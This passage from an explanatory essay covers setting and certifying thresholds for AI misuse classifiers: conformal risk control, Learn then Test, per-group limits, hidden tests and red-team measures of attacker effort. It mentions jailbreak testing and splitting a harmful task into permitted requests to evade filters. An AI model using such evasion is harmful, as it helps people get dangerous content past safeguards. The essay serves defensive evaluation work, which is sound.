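Suppose a team has 1,000 held-out harmful cases and wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%, so α is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest score leaves a 2.9% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1%. Using the sixth-lowest raises that chance to 6.6%, which is above the 5% allowed, so the team should use the fifth. If the five lowest scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.14, the classifier blocks everything that scores 0.14 or more and misses four of the 1,000 test cases. A threshold that missed ten cases, for an observed miss rate of exactly 1%, would have a 58%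 chance of exceeding the limit.

The team then measures false blocks at 0.14 on a separate set of harmless requests. If there are too many, the team needs a better classifier or a looser limit.

When harmful cases are scarce, only a loose limit on missed cases may be realistic. Tong and colleagues applied the method to 6,365 observations of countries, only 60 of which preceded a mass killing by the state. They suggest that a 20% limit on missed cases, held with 90% confidence, might be reasonable for researchers who can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations.

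Wrong labels usually make the method too strict, because harmless cases labelled harmful pull the threshold down. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the rank to account for wrong labels, making the threshold less conservative. The guarantee is then only approximate, but it gets closer to exact as the sample grows.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method with a weaker guarantee that can take account of partial failures. The makers give each outcome a loss, such as 1 for a full weapons recipe, 0.2 for a useful hint and 0 for a block. Then they follow three steps:

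1. For n held-out harmful cases, find the loss on each case at every threshold.
2. At each threshold, add up the losses, add one more loss of the worst possible size, and divide by n + 1.
3. Use the loosest threshold at which the result is within the limit.

If every miss has a loss of 1, this permits nine misses in 1,000 cases at a 1% limit, because (9 + 1)/1,001 is just under 1%. However, the guarantee holds only on average over many possible test sets. For any one test set, the chance that the true miss rate is above 1% is about 46%. Single runs also varied in Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiment, which set a 10% limit on the share of each intestinal polyp that an image classifier missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many runs exceeded 10%.

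The method assumes that the held-out cases and the next request are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. This second assumption can fail when a classifier refers cases to people, because tired reviewers may miss more as referrals increase. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) restates another condition, that the most conservative setting always meets the target. A system that sends every flagged request to a weaker model might not satisfy this, since the weaker model may sometimes give harmful answers.

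Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared this average guarantee with one that holds with high probability, using each to limit false alarms in monitors that check a model's output as it is generated. On mathematics problems, the average version caught more wrong answers. The researchers suggest the stricter version when a single violation would be serious and there is enough data, so it is the better choice for severe misuse.

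### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a method that can enforce several limits at once. The method works even if stricter thresholds don't reduce the loss.

1. Before looking at the held-out cases, list the settings to consider, such as pairs of thresholds for allowing and blocking.
2. For each setting and each limit, calculate a p-value, which is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit.
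3. Keep only the largest p-value for each setting, so that a setting passes only if it meets every limit.
4. Correct for the number of settings. The simplest way is to divide the tolerated risk δ by that number and compare each p-value with the result. Alternatively, test the settings in an order fixed in advance, compare each p-value with the full δ, and stop at the first failure.
5. Choose any setting that passed, for example the one with the fewest false blocks. If none passed, the method certifies nothing.

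The held-out cases must be independent draws from the same source as future requests.

The next table compares the methods on 1,000 harmful cases with a 1% limit. Methods that use a tolerated risk have it set to 5%. The last two columns show how many harmless requests the two classifiers from the earlier examples would typically block.

| How the makers choose the threshold | Misses permitted | Chance that the true miss rate is above 1% | Harmless blocked, means 3 apart | Harmless blocked, means 5 apart |
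|---|---|---|---|---|
| No observed misses | 0 | 0.004% | 60% | 3.9% |
| Learn then Test, 100 thresholds, simplest correction | 1 | 0.05% | 48% | 2.0% |
| Umbrella method, or Learn then Test in a fixed order | 4 | 2.9% | 35% | 0.8% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 46% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Observed miss rate of at most 1% | 10 | 58% | 24% | 0.4% |

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested Learn then Test on six datasets, four of them about moderation and safety. They set a limit on the share of allowed items that were harmful or, for search, the share of discarded results that were relevant. Thresholds set by treating the models' scores as accurate probabilities exceeded the limit in 42% of settings, compared with 52% for thresholds based on the observed error rate and 7.8% for Learn then Test.

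The method's main drawback was that it often could not certify any threshold. At a 5% limit, it certified one for only 10 of the 47 combinations of model and dataset. For the other 37, the system would have had to block everything or keep everything.

Better classifiers earned more certificates under this rule. At a 15% limit, a small open model called Kev earned a certificate on one of the six datasets. After 37 minutes of further training on about 10,000 examples, it earned one on all six. The method can also reduce overblocking. On one moderation dataset, a commercial model called Jev allowed 69% of harmless requests when Messoudi and Mansar took its scores at face value, and 97% when they used Learn then Test. Both thresholds met the 15% limit.

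Messoudi and Mansar's measure would be a poor choice for real traffic. Like selective risk, it stays low when harm is rare, even if the classifier allows every request. Limiting the share of harmful requests that get through avoids this problem.

None of the three methods protects against attackers who change their approach, because the guarantees apply only to requests like the held-out cases. Makers also need to redo the calculation after a model update. Shire and Kim found that an update can greatly change a threshold's error rates even when the classifier still ranks requests well.

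### Limiting every outcome, for every group

A budget also has to limit how many harmless requests a classifier blocks, or the classifier could meet it by blocking everything. Similarly, *Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends reporting both error rates for automated checks on agents' work.

Suppose the budget permits 1% false allows, and the classifier may block or refer at most 2% of harmless requests. In the example with two bell curves, a classifier can meet both limits only if the means are at least 4.4 apart. A team with a weaker classifier can't pass by moving the threshold or turning referrals into blocks. It has to improve the classifier or overfit it to the test.

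An overall limit can hide severe errors among many minor ones. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes separate limits for critical errors, so that good performance elsewhere can't offset them. When software reads an invoice, misreading a letter in a description matters far less than misreading a total of 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. Each critical limit applies to an upper confidence bound, and the makers fix the limits before they see the results. The proposal is theoretical, but it would suit safety classifiers, where a missed insult shouldn't count as much as a missed weapons recipe.

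Xiang and colleagues used Learn then Test to apply separate error limits to groups of surgical videos. They needed to know which videos were disputed only when setting the threshold, so the finished system doesn't have to recognize them. A safety team could do the same with harmful requests that its experts disagree about.

Setting a separate limit for each group requires more data. For a 10% limit with 90% confidence, Xiang and colleagues needed at least 22 disputed videos, but one public dataset had only 20. If a team divides 1,000 harmful cases into ten equal groups, a group's true miss rate could be as high as 3% even if the classifier misses none of its 100 cases. More tests also make a good classifier more likely to fail at least one by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 35% chance of passing them all.

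Harmless requests also need group limits, because a filter can block most biologists and still have a low average block rate across all users. Group limits don't prevent corpus fitting, and they also let a team improve its score by moving difficult cases into a group with a looser limit.

### Comparing classifiers at the same false-block rate

A company choosing between classifiers can set their thresholds so that they all have the same false-block rate, then compare their miss rates. At a 1% false-block rate, the weaker classifier from the earlier examples misses 25% of harmful requests and the better one misses 0.4%.

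*BioFirewall* (2026) compares two ways to screen biological sequences, with each threshold set to wrongly flag 1 in 100 harmless sequences. A trained classifier caught 63% of the dangerous sequences, and a search for similarity to known sequences caught 23%. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the classifier's 63% runs from 45% to 98%.

A classifier can't score better in this comparison by overblocking, but the result depends on the harmless cases in the test. If they are too easy, a classifier with a low false-block rate on the test can have a high one among scientists. A matched comparison also only ranks classifiers, so the best one may still miss too much harmful content.

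### Hidden and regularly replaced tests

The best protection against corpus fitting is a test that the developers can't see. Xiang and colleagues came close. They recorded digital fingerprints of their protocol, code, models and thresholds before they downloaded any test labels, so any later change would have been detectable. They then evaluated the 300 test videos once.

A company that releases new versions every few months can't rely on one test for long. Even if it sees only whether each version passed, it learns something each time, and it may keep a version that did well by chance. New cases fix this, but they should come from new sources and authors, because a classifier can learn the style of a collection without seeing the test cases.

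New tests can also differ in difficulty. To allow for this, testers can run the previous version of the classifier on the new cases too, and keep the old cases for regression checks. Replacing the test often works much better with an upper bound on the miss rate than with a target of zero misses. If each quarterly test permits four misses in 1,000 harmful requests, a classifier with a 0.1% miss rate has about a 99% chance of passing four tests in a row, while one with a 1% miss rate has about a 3% chance of passing even one.

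Hidden tests are expensive, because experts have to write and label the cases. They also do nothing about overblocking unless they include harmless requests.

### Attacker effort in place of a miss rate

For the most severe harms, a company could limit how easily people can get harmful help instead of how many requests from a fixed set get through. In Clymer and colleagues' method, skilled testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each tester obtains over time. If the system would have banned a tester's account, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one. Experts then estimate how long real attackers would persist and how likely they are to succeed, which gives an estimate of expected harm.

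This is harder to pass by fitting a corpus, because the testers change their approach when something fails. It also gives the company credit for account bans and quick repairs, which a classifier's miss rate leaves out. Like a miss rate, though, it doesn't limit false blocks.

The estimate depends on judgments that are hard to check, especially about attackers' patience. The testers must also be at least as capable as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so their example doesn't cover a well-funded group. Hours of testing are a noisy measure, as the red-team results for Anthropic's classifiers showed, so it makes sense to use attacker effort alongside a miss rate.

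### A fuller specification

The following requirements could replace the target "zero false allows, at most 5% abstentions." The numbers are illustrative, and each limit on an error rate applies to the upper 95% confidence bound.

| Part of the target | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Severe harm | Fewer than 1% of harmful requests get through (at most 4 misses in 1,000 cases) |
| Moderate harm | Fewer than 5% get through (at most 38 misses in 1,000 cases) |
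| All harmless requests | At most 1% refused, and at most 5% refused, referred or sent to a weaker model |
| Harmless biology and security requests | At most 5% refused, and at most 15% refused, referred or sent to a weaker model |
| Test cases | Hidden from the developers, labelled in advance, used once per version and replaced every quarter |
| Attackers | 30 skilled testers spend 100 hours each, and none finds a universal jailbreak |
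| Each severe miss | The company investigates it and keeps it in the published count |

A request counts as a miss if any part of the system gives harmful help, including a human reviewer or the weaker model. The 5% cap now covers every harmless request that doesn't get a normal answer, so relabelling blocks as fallbacks doesn't help meet the cap.

A classifier that blocks everything fails this test, and so does the weaker classifier from the examples, which would have to act on about 35% of harmless requests to meet the limit for severe harm. The better one could meet that limit by acting on only 0.8%. It could use the rest of its 5% allowance to reduce its miss rate to about 0.04%, as long as it stayed within the limits for biology and security.

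A team that wants to promise a miss rate below 0.1% for severe harm needs a larger test. With 10,000 independent cases, it could again permit four misses.

A company could still game this specification. It could classify difficult requests as moderate, which would raise the number of permitted misses from 4 to 38. It could choose harmless test cases that are easier than its users' real questions, or hire testers who know only old techniques. Even if 30 good testers all fail, almost 10% of similar testers could still succeed. Attackers could also divide a harmful task into requests that the policy permits, so that no single answer counts as a miss.

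An outside organization could prevent some of this by choosing the cases and testers, and by rating each case's severity before seeing any scores. It would still need access to the company's logs to check that the classifier reads all the traffic it is supposed to.
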